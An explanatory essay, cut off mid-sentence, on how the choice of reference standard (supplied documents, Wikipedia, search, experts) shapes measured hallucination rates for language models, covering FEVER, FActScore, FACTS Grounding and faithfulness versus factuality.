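# What language model claims are checked against: choosing the reference standard of truth

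## What a reference standard is and why every falsehood rate needs one

Some of what language models write is false, and researchers often call these falsehoods hallucinations. Developers, buyers and regulators want to know how common they are. To find out, somebody has to check a sample of the model's statements against something. The reference standard is the evidence or judgement used for this check, together with the rules for using it. It may be a set of documents that the user gave the model, a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, the results of a web search, or the judgement of experts.

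The term "reference standard" comes from medicine. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that is free of error. Because a test's measured accuracy can change with how the reference standard is defined, the checklist asks researchers to describe the standard in enough detail for others to repeat the study, and to justify their choice where alternatives exist.

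Figures for language models do not always come with that information. Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes in hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, the state of Texas thought the figure was "likely inaccurate" and reached a settlement with the company. The company must now either disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The disclosure must include how the metrics are calculated, according to *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), by the law firm Orrick. A rate of 1 in 100,000 means little to a hospital that doesn't know what the company counted and what it checked the notes against.

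### From a long answer to a number

Suppose a user asks for a short biography and the model writes two hundred words, some right and some wrong. A single verdict on the whole answer would be useless, so the checker splits it into claims, or atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one checkable piece of information. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for holding AI systems to standards of truthfulness, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give the example of a forecast of rain in New York and none in San Francisco, which makes two claims. They add that a claim may have more than one reading. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but false if it refers to volume. They advise deciding what a statement claims separately from whether it is true, and weighting each reading by how likely a listener is to take it that way.

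Splitting an answer into claims can be unreliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic scorer twice over the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also checked 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 of them were not claims.

For each claim, the checker looks for relevant passages in the reference. A judge, either a person or another language model, compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict. The verdict is *supported* if the reference backs the claim, *contradicted* if it conflicts with the claim, and *not found* if it does not settle the matter. A scoring rule turns each verdict into a mark, and the checker averages the marks.

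The verdicts go back to *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset for automatic fact-checking. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO, and recorded the sentences that justified each SUPPORTED or REFUTED label. NOTENOUGHINFO meant that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses the same three labels to test language models as fact-checkers.

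These labels describe a relation between a claim and a text. One of the FEVER claims was "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer. Because people can hold two citizenships, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose NOTENOUGHINFO unless they found something more explicit. Annotators were also told not to use their own knowledge of the world, so even one who was quite certain that Shakira holds no Canadian passport should still choose that label. People do not always agree even under such rules, although these claims were only about nine words long and were checked against a single encyclopaedia. When five annotators labelled each of about 7,500 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

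### What the number measures

Write R for the reference standard and s for the scoring rule. The measured falsehood rate is then

F(R, s) = (claims that s marks false, given the verdicts under R) ÷ (all claims scored).

The rule determines whether claims marked *not found* count as false. They do under a strict rule, while a lenient rule counts only contradicted claims as false. Many researchers report the complement of the strict rate. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a method for correcting long answers, defines the "factual precision" of an answer "with respect to a knowledge source" as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. F under the strict rule is one minus this precision.

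What most people want to know is something else, namely

T = (claims that are in fact false) ÷ (all claims scored).

R does not appear in T. Nobody observes T directly either, since to count the false claims someone must first decide which ones are false, and needs evidence to do so. Subtracting one quantity from the other gives

F − T = (true claims marked false − false claims let through) ÷ (all claims scored).

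The two kinds of mistake, missing false claims and marking true claims as false, can cancel out in the reported rate. If 10 of 100 claims are false, a checker who catches 4 of them and wrongly marks 6 true claims as false will report the correct rate of 10 percent, even though most of the claims marked false are true.

Mistakes enter in two places. A reference error is a fault in the evidence itself, and a judge error is a misreading of that evidence. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives a rare count of both. An automatic checker had compared a model's medical answers with a collection of cardiology guidelines and refuted claims on 606 occasions. On review, the claim really did contradict the guidelines in 284 of these cases. In 235 it was consistent with them and the checker had simply misjudged it, and in 50 it was correct according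 to an outside source, with nothing in the guidelines directly against it. The remaining 37 came from differences between versions of the guidelines. Fewer than half of the apparent falsehoods, then, were what they seemed. (The review covered only refuted claims, so it gives no idea of how many false claims the checker had passed.)

Statistical methods can account for judge error. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) relates a model's true failure rate to the rate that an imperfect judge reports, using the probability that the judge flags a wrong response and the probability that it flags a correct one. The method needs a small set of responses with known ground truth. But someone has to label those responses by consulting some reference, and any error in that reference carries over into the labels that the method treats as true.

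In a study by Amatya and colleagues, the choice of reference standard R affected scores more than the choice of training method did. The study compared five training methods intended to make models more factual, checking claims in biographies against web search results. When the same claims were checked against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

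### One claim, four references

In an invented example, a model writes that Helen Marsh, a councillor in a small town, voted against closing the town library in 2019. She actually abstained.

| Reference standard | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Documents supplied by the user | The council's budget reports, which give the cost of the library but no votes | Not found |
| Wikipedia | No article on Marsh, and no mention of the vote in the article on the town | Not found |
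| Search results | A local newspaper report that lists Marsh among the votes against | Supported |
| An expert | The former council clerk, who kept the minutes and knows that the newspaper confused two councillors | Contradicted |

The claim and what happened in the council chamber are the same in every row. The lenient rule counts the claim as a falsehood only if the checker asks the clerk. The strict rule counts it as one in every row except the newspaper's, but it gets the right result from Wikipedia for a bad reason. Wikipedia has nothing on the vote, so the rule would also have marked the true claim, that Marsh abstained, as false.

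If the user's documents had included the newspaper cutting, the model would have repeated its source correctly and still been wrong about Marsh. Researchers call agreement with a text the model was given *faithfulness* (or grounding), and agreement with the world *factuality*.

### Truth, or support by a source

We can interpret that table in two ways. The first is that the claim was false all along, whoever checked it and whatever they found. Evans and colleagues adopt this common-sense view in its most modest form: the statement "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On this view, a reference is an instrument, like a thermometer, and the newspaper was a faulty one.

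The other view, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) take in *FACTSCORE*, is that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a source that users consider trustworthy. Their measure uses Wikipedia as its reference and checks only whether Wikipedia supports the statement. This view has much in its favor, because sources conflict, and a checker who reports whether a named source supports a statement is reporting an observation that others can repeat.

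As an account of truth, though, this view has two problems. Users presumably consider one source more trustworthy than another because more of what it contains is true, so the view relies on the notion it was meant to do without. It also cannot explain what was wrong with the newspaper. If there is nothing more to truth than support, nobody has a reason to prefer the clerk's score to the search-based one.

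The instrument view has a practical weakness instead. Nobody can measure its target without some reference, so it is tempting to publish F as if it were T. The same temptation exists in medical testing. The US Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. Sensitivity is how often a test is right about people with the condition, and specificity is how often it is right about people without it. A manufacturer that can compare its test only with some other test does the same arithmetic, but the guidance recommends calling the result "percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

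Something similar seems right for language models. We want a falsehood rate because we care whether claims are true, but the checker measures whether R supports them, so the accurate label for the rate is "false against R". Amatya and colleagues take nearly this position, calling current scores proxies for factuality and writing that automatic scores alone should not certify that a system is reliable.

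### How a truthfulness standard would judge the claim

*Truthful AI* offers a way to answer the separate question of whether the model did anything wrong in repeating the newspaper. Evans and colleagues want rules about what AI systems say, regardless of what the systems may believe. Truthfulness (asserting only what is true) is a more demanding standard than honesty (asserting only what one believes), but it is easier to check because nobody has to work out what it means for a program to have beliefs.

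Society often does not know which statements are false, so the proposed rule concerns *suspected falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. It penalises a suspected falsehood only if it is *negligent*, meaning that an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem at the time. To test for negligence, evaluators might look at what other AI systems would have said in the same situation, and judge the statement negligent if nearly all of them would have been much more accurate or would have answered "I don't know".

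These two tests use different evidence. Evaluators judging whether a claim is likely false may use everything known, including facts that came to light after the model made it. When judging negligence, they should consider only what the system could easily have found, or what its developer or owner should have given it. Once the clerk has spoken, the claim about Marsh is a suspected falsehood, but probably not a negligent one, since the only accessible evidence was a newspaper that it was reasonable to trust. The right reference depends partly on what the rate is for, so a regulator could properly count the claim in a rate of falsehoods and leave it out of a rate of negligence.

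Evans and colleagues accept that any process for settling the truth will make errors, and they worry that political interests could capture it or that its verdicts could become dogma. They want many verdicts to stay provisional, and they would permit any statement, even that the Earth is flat, if it comes with enough expressed doubt. These allowances limit the damage from a bad reference standard, but they also encourage developers to add excessive caveats to every answer. The main deterrent is that users would find the caveats annoying.

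### What an auditor certifies

*Truthful AI* distinguishes adjudication, in which evaluators examine an alleged violation after a system is in use, from certification, in which they assess a whole system before its release. An adjudicator can check a single disputed claim directly, for example by telephoning a records clerk, but a certifier needs a falsehood rate for the whole system.

A certified rate is a measured falsehood rate that an auditor vouches for, usually as an upper limit with a stated confidence, such as "with 95 percent confidence, at most 4 percent of claims in answers to questions of this kind are false when checked against R". *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) gives similar certificates, which bound with high confidence the probability that a model correctly answers a prompt drawn from a stated distribution.

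A confidence level accounts only for sampling error. To certify a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 independently drawn outputs and find no failures, because a system that failed at a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass that test about 5 percent of the time. Even a sample that large would not correct for a faulty reference standard. The FDA likewise notes that adding more patients to a study does not reduce bias.

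The auditor must fix the reference standard R before drawing the sample. Someone who scores the answers against four references and then chooses one can pick the one that gives the lowest rate. The stated confidence then no longer holds, because it was calculated on the assumption that the results did not influence the choice of reference.

Appeals also distort the falsehood rate, though less obviously, when only the claims marked false are rechecked. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 claims and marks 100 false. The developer objects, so the auditor checks those 100 against a second source, clears 40, and certifies a rate of 6 percent. The 900 claims that passed are not rechecked. If one in twenty of them is false, there are 45 more false claims, and the rate is 10.5 percent. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises manufacturers against using its results to estimate accuracy,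 because it assumes without evidence that the two original methods were right whenever they agreed.

Fixing R includes specifying how its sources will be used. When a reference combines several methods, the FDA treats the procedure for combining them as part of the standard. It also wants a new standard to be constructed independently of the results of the test under study, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. For a language model, the auditor would decide in advance which edition of Wikipedia or which search engine to use, in what order to consult the sources, who judges, and how to score claims the sources don't cover. If the auditor discovers halfway through that a source, such as the local newspaper, is unreliable, the remedy is to rescore the whole sample under a corrected R, including the claims that passed the first time, and to publish both rates, each with its reference.

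## Supplied documents as the reference, and why faithfulness is not factuality

The documents a user supplies are the easiest reference to fix in advance. The user gives the model a contract, a patient's record or a news article and asks for a summary or an answer, and the checker compares the result with that same text. Nobody has to search for evidence or agree on which outside source to trust. However, this comparison measures faithfulness rather than factuality, so a summary that repeats the document's errors can still pass.

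### Misstating a document and adding to it

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated two kinds of unfaithful content in automatic summaries. *Intrinsic* errors misstate material that is in the document, while *extrinsic* content comes from outside it. In one example, the source article was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary called Khan a former mayor, which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is extrinsic because the name Nigel isn't in the article. A third dated the election to 2016, which is also extrinsic because the article gives no year, although the date is correct.

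Maynez and colleagues measured how common such departures were using 500 BBC articles from XSum, which pairs each article with the one-sentence introduction its journalist wrote. They compared five summaries of each article, four from automatic systems and the journalist's own. Three trained annotators marked the words in each summary that the article did not support, and the team counted only words that all three had marked. By that count, 73 to 79 percent of the systems' summaries contained something unfaithful, as did 77 percent of the journalists' sentences.

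The journalists presumably had their facts right. They wrote those sentences to appear above the article, and often included true details that the article did not repeat. A checker who applied the strict rule with the article as the reference would still fail three of every four sentences.

In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true, and found that most were not. The best system, built on the language model BERT, produced faithful summaries 26.9 percent of the time and unfaithful but true ones 7.8 percent of the time. Over 90 percent of the extrinsic content in the study was wrong.

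An unfaithfulness rate roughly matches a falsehood rate only if nearly everything a model adds is false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that about half of what a model added was true. The study checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. The articles supported 1,921 of these, and another 55 misused something in the article. Of the 862 that came from outside the article, 441 were true and 421 were not. One of the true additions was in a summary that correctly identified "Mr Juncker", the only name the article gave, as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

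Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Maynez and colleagues accepted a summary as true only if annotators found support for everything in it, so a summary with a correct date and one wrong name was not accepted. Cao and colleagues marked the name and the date separately. Their 421 also includes items that annotators could neither confirm nor refute online, so the true share may be higher still. The studies also tested different systems, and neither share can be assumed to hold for a current model.

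### What serves as the fact

The definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic errors have shifted since 2020. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic error as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. These are the verdicts *contradicted* and *not found*, with a supplied document as the reference. The change reclassifies some cases. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and a journalist who writes "President Obama". They call this error intrinsic because it combines material from the article in a way the article does not support. Under the survey's definition it would be extrinsic, because nothing in the article contradicts it.

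The meaning of "factuality" is less settled because, as Ji and colleagues point out, researchers differ on what counts as "the fact". Maynez and colleagues meant facts about the world, while others have meant the source document, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues, but some still use the word to mean faithfulness. For example, Google's best-known test of faithfulness reports its result as a "factuality score".

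Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a program that tells contradicted claims from unsupported ones automatically. A language model first splits the answer into claims. The program then cuts the document into pieces at five scales, from the whole text down to sixteenths, which makes up to 31 pieces. For each piece k and claim c, a small classifier estimates the probability that the piece supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The claim's score is

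score(c) = (highest probability of support from any k) − (highest probability of contradiction from any k).

A score near 1 means the document supports the claim, and a clearly negative score means the document contradicts it. If no piece bears on the claim, both terms are small and the score is close to 0, which corresponds to *not found*. The score is also close to 0 if one piece strongly supports the claim and another strongly contradicts it, so a document that contradicts itself can score about the same as one that doesn't address the claim. The program flags the whole answer if any claim scores 0 or less.

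### Four cases and a worked example

Whether a claim is faithful to a supplied document is separate from whether it is true. If the document is the newspaper report from the library example, which wrongly lists Helen Marsh among the votes against closure, then the claim that she voted against closure is faithful but false.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the report** | "The council voted on the library in 2019." The date is in the report and is correct. | "Marsh voted against closing the library." This repeats the newspaper's mistake. |
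| **Unfaithful to the report** | "Marsh abstained." This contradicts the report but is what happened. | "Marsh chaired the meeting." The report does not mention a chair, and it was somebody else. |

Suppose a model summarises a longer document in 100 claims. Ninety of them repeat what the document says, and 3 of those are false. The model added the other 10 from outside the document, and 7 of those are true. None of the additions conflicts with the document.

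Under the strict rule, 10 percent of the claims are unfaithful to the document. Under the lenient rule none are, because the document contradicts nothing in the summary. When the claims are checked against the world, 6 percent are false. The model copied 3 of these false claims from the document and made up the other 3. Only 3 of the 10 unfaithful claims are false, and half of the false claims count as faithful under the strict rule.

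More generally, let a be the share of claims that the model adds, w the share of those additions that are wrong, and d the share of the repeated claims on which the document is wrong. If the model repeats the document accurately wherever it uses it, then

unfaithful rate = a

false rate = (1 − a)d + aw.

Making a model more faithful makes it more truthful only if w is greater than d. In the example, a is 0.1, w is 0.3 and d is 3/90. If the developer trains the model to add nothing, the unfaithful rate falls to zero and the false rate falls to d, about 3.3 percent, because the additions were wrong more often than the document was. If the document had been wrong on 40 of the 90 claims, removing the additions would have raised the false rate from 43 percent to 44 percent.

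### How FACTS Grounding works

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for FACTS Grounding, the Google test with the "factuality score".

1. Human writers choose a document from the web, on a subject such as finance, law or medicine. The average length is 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and the maximum is 32,000.
2. They write a request that calls for a long answer, together with an instruction to use only the document. In one case the document is about a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and what will happen to the people who do the job now.
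3. The model under test writes its answer.
4. Other language models, acting as judges, decide whether the answer deals with the request. "The company faced challenges in Q3" may agree perfectly with a financial report, but it is no use to somebody who asked why revenue fell. Such an answer is ineligible and scores nothing.
5. The judges decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
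6. Each judge's score is the share of answers that pass, and the final score is the average over the judges.

Jacovi and colleagues treat the document as the only authority and bar outside knowledge even where it conflicts with the document, so a model would fail for correcting the newspaper's mistake about Marsh but pass if it repeated the mistake.

An answer fails if even one of its claims is unsupported, so a model can score 69 percent when far fewer than 31 percent of its claims lack support. For example, if each answer contains 20 claims and each claim independently has a 1.8 percent chance of being unsupported, about 69 percent of answers will pass.

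The original panel had three judges from three companies because models tend to favour their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that these judges rated their own answers about 3 percent higher on average. In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which keeps the documents and requests but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

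Cheng and colleagues tested these two judges on 320 answers that people had already labelled, 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The counts here can be worked out from the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the ungrounded answers and failed 42 of the grounded ones. It failed 75 answers in total, close to the human count of 68, but more than half of those 75 were answers that people had judged grounded. GPT-5 failed 115 answers. It passed only 22 of the ungrounded answers but failed 69 of the grounded ones. Averaged over the two judges, 30 percent of the answers failed, against 21 percent by the human labels.

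Judges, then, still make errors even when the evidence is a single document they have been given. *FaithBench* (2025) also supports this. It collects summaries on which popular automatic detectors had disagreed, with labels from human experts, and most detectors were right on only about half of them. The summaries were chosen to be hard, so the detectors presumably do better on ordinary ones.

### The same models in a different order

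The FACTS Leaderboard combines the grounding test with three others. In one of them, a model answers short questions from memory and a judge marks its answers against an answer key. These are some of the percentages Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, each with a margin of error of two to three points.

| Model | Grounding in a document | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
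| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on grounding, which tests answers based on a supplied document, but thirteen points lower on closed-book questions. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth of fifteen models on closed-book questions and fourteenth on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked ninth on closed-book questions and second on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall average, but a buyer who looked only at that average would not learn that three cheaper or older models did at least as well on grounding.

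Hmm.

That is a fair reaction to such a table, because the two tests differ in more than their references. One requires long answers, which fail if they contain a single error, while the other requires only a name or a number. Cheng and colleagues also kept only closed-book questions that five openly available models had all failed. The scores show that skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at the other, but because of these other differences they don't isolate the effect of the reference. Amatya and colleagues did isolate it, by checking the same biographies against two sources.

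### Documents that are wrong on purpose

A model that repeats an accurate document is both faithful and truthful, so an ordinary test cannot separate faithfulness from truthfulness. Researchers have therefore given models inaccurate documents.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) took about 1,000 school science questions and used a language model to write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt told the model under test to use only the passage, and answers were scored by whether they matched it. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly. With the false passages, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5 percent of the time, while people did so 95 percent of the time on a subset of the questions. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, defends this way of scoring, arguing that a model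 should be able to give answers that fit the context even if they are inaccurate.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) instead scored this behaviour as an error. It altered the answers in documents behind 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, then measured how often a model that had been right without the document switched to the document's false answer. GPT-4o did this in 60.8 percent of such cases and Claude Opus in 31.3 percent. Models were less likely to adopt the false answer as the alterations became more absurd. For example, GPT-4o accepted a document that changed the tennis player Sandy Gumulya's name to "Sandra Gumulya", but gave the correct name when the document said "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

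GPT-4o thus appears to rely too much on its memory in one study and too much on the supplied documents in the other. The studies used different questions and prompts, so the two percentages are compatible, but the scoring rules conflict. A model that always copied the document would get full marks under Ming and colleagues' rule and fail on every altered document in the other test.

More recent models still have this problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models a false scientific rule with several worked examples that followed it, then asked a question about the real world. The prompts hinted that the rule had no authority, such as by calling it somebody's personal theory, so the user clearly wanted the true answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.6 percent of the time and followed the false rule 40.4 percent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed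 the false rule 81.9 percent of the time. In tests on smaller models, the worked examples misled the models far more than the statement of the rule did. Existing training methods that improve a model's ability to learn from examples lowered the share of true answers by up to 15 points.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found almost no conflict of this kind in a plainer task. They gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some accurate and some with the names or dates swapped, and asked for sentences stating those facts. On a scale of 1 to 5, faithfulness was only 0.05 points lower for the false facts. A different judge put the gap at 0.18 on the same sentences. Even the 0.05 gap may come from the judge, which scored all the sentences higher than human annotators did, especially those based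 on accurate facts.

In one of the exceptions, a list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. Although 1620 is the correct date, writing it was an error under the instructions.

The contrast between these results is probably due in large part to the difference in tasks, because a question prompts a model to use what it has learned, while a request to turn data into sentences does not. The difficulty of the text matters too. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing invented documents with real ones that differ in structure or difficulty, so that a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with memory. It instead fills the same template with real and fictitious details and keeps the questions the same.

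A model can report both the document's answer and the one from its memory, but all of this scoring assumes that it must choose between them. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes answers that contain the document's value, the correct value, and an objection that the source appears to be wrong. The original scoring method discarded these answers as undetermined. They never appeared in models below 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but made up a quarter of the records for a model with 14 billion.

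For most users that is the best answer available, and a claim-by-claim check can give it credit if the checker treats the attribution as part of the claim. "The newspaper lists Marsh among the votes against closure" is both true and faithful, even though "Marsh voted against closure" is false.

### Does the distinction confuse causes with criteria?

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) calls the division into faithfulness and factuality misleading. According to the paper, the division treats any correct output as faithful, and so confuses the source of an error (misreading the input, or ignorance of the world) with the criterion for calling it an error. In the paper's example, a document says Google was founded in 2001 and a model answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the document.

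That is a real case, and it belongs with "Marsh abstained" in the table above. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues called correct information that is not in the document a "factual hallucination", and wrote that it could be intrinsic or extrinsic. Their definitions don't make a true claim faithful, so the objection fails against them, though it would succeed against anyone who used a single score for faithfulness and factuality.

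The replacement proposed by Hajji and colleagues also defines intrinsic errors by comparison with the input but extrinsic errors by their cause, which is close to the confusion they set out to remove. They keep "intrinsic" for output that contradicts or oversteps the input, but use "extrinsic" for output with no grounding in the model's training data. (They attribute this definition of "extrinsic" to Ji and colleagues, who in fact define it by what the source document can verify.) A checker can establish a contradiction by reading the document, but would need the training data to establish that a claim has no basis in it, and developers rarely share that data. Hajji and colleagues avoid needing it by assuming that models have trained on all of Wikipedia.

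They are right that causes matter to anyone trying to fix a model. In their experiments, methods that sample several answers and look for disagreement worked well on their extrinsic errors but generally failed on intrinsic ones. Measuring how much weight the model gave to the input while writing worked better for those. An auditor estimating a rate doesn't need to know the causes, provided that the two criteria stay separate.

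### Which measure suits which product

A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in it, including a clause with the wrong date, because that is what the parties signed. The same is true of a witness statement or a company's refund policy. In these cases the text itself is the reference standard, so the unfaithful rate under the strict rule is the one to certify.

For news summaries aimed at the general public, Maynez and colleagues accept additions to the source that are true and improve the summary, such as background on the game in a sports report. Penalising such additions would push developers towards duller summaries that are not always more accurate. Ji and colleagues report that researchers tolerate little unfaithfulness in summaries but more in open-ended conversation, where they also want to keep the user engaged. A chatbot that answers health questions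 without a source document can be checked only for factuality.

Software that drafts clinical notes needs to be measured for both faithfulness and factuality. If a patient's record lists an allergy the patient does not have, a note that repeats the error is faithful to the record but may lead a doctor to withhold the right drug. The vendor can reasonably promise that its notes match the record, but the hospital also has to know how often the record is wrong.

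Operators of assistants that answer from retrieved documents also need both rates to know what to repair. If answers are often unfaithful, the problem is in the model. If they are faithful but often false, the operator should look for better documents, because training the model to follow the current ones more closely would only make it repeat their errors more often.

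## Wikipedia as the reference

Most people who ask a chatbot a question supply no document with it, so whoever checks the answer has to find the evidence. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate because it covers many subjects and anyone can download all of it for free. FEVER's annotators used it in 2018, and in 2023 FActScore, by Min and colleagues, extended the idea from single sentences to long answers by language models. As recently as October 2026, Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

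### How FActScore works

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in each answer that a given knowledge source supports, averaged over the requests the model answers. The average excludes requests that the model declines, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult ones. In the original tests, ChatGPT declined 14 percent of requests and the older InstructGPT declined fewer than 1 percent. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims alongside the score.

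FActScore applies the strict rule, in keeping with the view, discussed earlier, that truthfulness should depend on a source users trust. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Whether C supports a claim is not open to debate.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. The pieces of information in C do not conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against English Wikipedia because the task comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Birthplaces, jobs and dates are specific and leave little room for argument, which helps with the first assumption. Wikipedia covers people well and is fairly consistent about them, which helps with the third. Biographies don't help with the second, since a wrong middle name lowers a model's score as much as an invented criminal conviction. Biographies also let the team vary how well known the subjects were. They drew 183 people, all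 with Wikipedia pages, from five levels of fame and four regions of the world.

Annotators split each biography into claims, starting from a language model's draft list, and a different group labelled the claims using Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. These systems date from early 2023, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

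The first assumption held fairly well. When two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims, depending on the system. But about 70 percent of their disagreements concerned debatable claims, such as that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. His Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but according to the text, somebody else had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented it.

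### Why thirty claims failed

The team had expected PerplexityAI to score higher than it did, because a system with web search could have scored 100 percent by copying the subject's Wikipedia page. They examined 30 of its unsupported claims, chosen at random, to find out why they lacked support.

| Why the claim failed | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted it | 13 | 43.3% |
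| The page did not mention it | 7 | 23.3% |
| It was subjective | 5 | 16.7% |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | 10.0% |
| It was irrelevant to the subject | 1 | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% |

Fewer than half of these claims conflicted with a particular sentence. Because the sample had only 30 claims, the share among all of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 61 percent.

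Min and colleagues call the seven unmentioned claims "page-level contradictions" because they reason that Wikipedia would have mentioned them if they were true. The strength of this reasoning depends on the claim. One claim was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other, which is decent evidence against the claim because film pages usually list the cast. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities. Many biographies leave out such donations, so their absence from his page is almost no evidence against the claim.

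The annotators' mistakes mostly involved facts that were in Wikipedia, but on a different page. For example, Zamfir Arbore's page does not mention that he worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page lists him among its staff. In the one case where the error was in Wikipedia itself, a table listed a single award for Sajid Nadiadwala's direction of the film *Kick*, while the text mentioned several. PerplexityAI had repeated the text, so its claim failed even though it came from the reference. Some of the subjective claims also failed, although PerplexityAI had copied them from quotations in the articles.

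Human checking cost about four dollars a biography, so the team also built an automatic version. It retrieves five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page and has a language model judge whether the claim is true. Some models judged wrongly even when given the right passage. They accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although the passage describes a Canadian architect. To catch such errors, the team added a second test that hides each word of the claim in turn and uses the retrieved text to estimate how likely that word is.

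With both tests, a small open model estimated ChatGPT's FActScore at 58.7 percent, close to the human figure of 58.3 percent. ChatGPT, judging its own biographies without the second test, estimated it at 65.1 percent. But ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, scoring 80 out of 100 to the small model's 71 on a measure that combines how many unsupported claims a judge catches with how many of the claims it flags are in fact unsupported. The small model made more mistakes, but they fell in both directions and cancelled out, so its judgments are accurate enough to estimate a rate but not to identify which sentences a user should distrust.

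### Checking Wikipedia itself

A sample of 30 with one faulty article is too small to show how often the reference is the source of the error. Two studies from 2025 tested Wikipedia directly.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, examined 1,485 Wikipedia biographies, including those of everyone in Min and colleagues' study. A Wikipedia article opens with a lead section that summarises the body, and most citations belong in the body. The team therefore checked claims in the lead against the body, and claims in the body against their cited sources. GPT-4o-mini judged about 49,000 lead claims and 98,500 body claims, selecting up to three sentences of evidence for each. The body did not support 19.3 percent of the lead claims, and the cited sources did not support 26.5 percent of the body claims. 82 percent of lead claims could not be traced to a source because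 the relevant sentences in the body had no citation.

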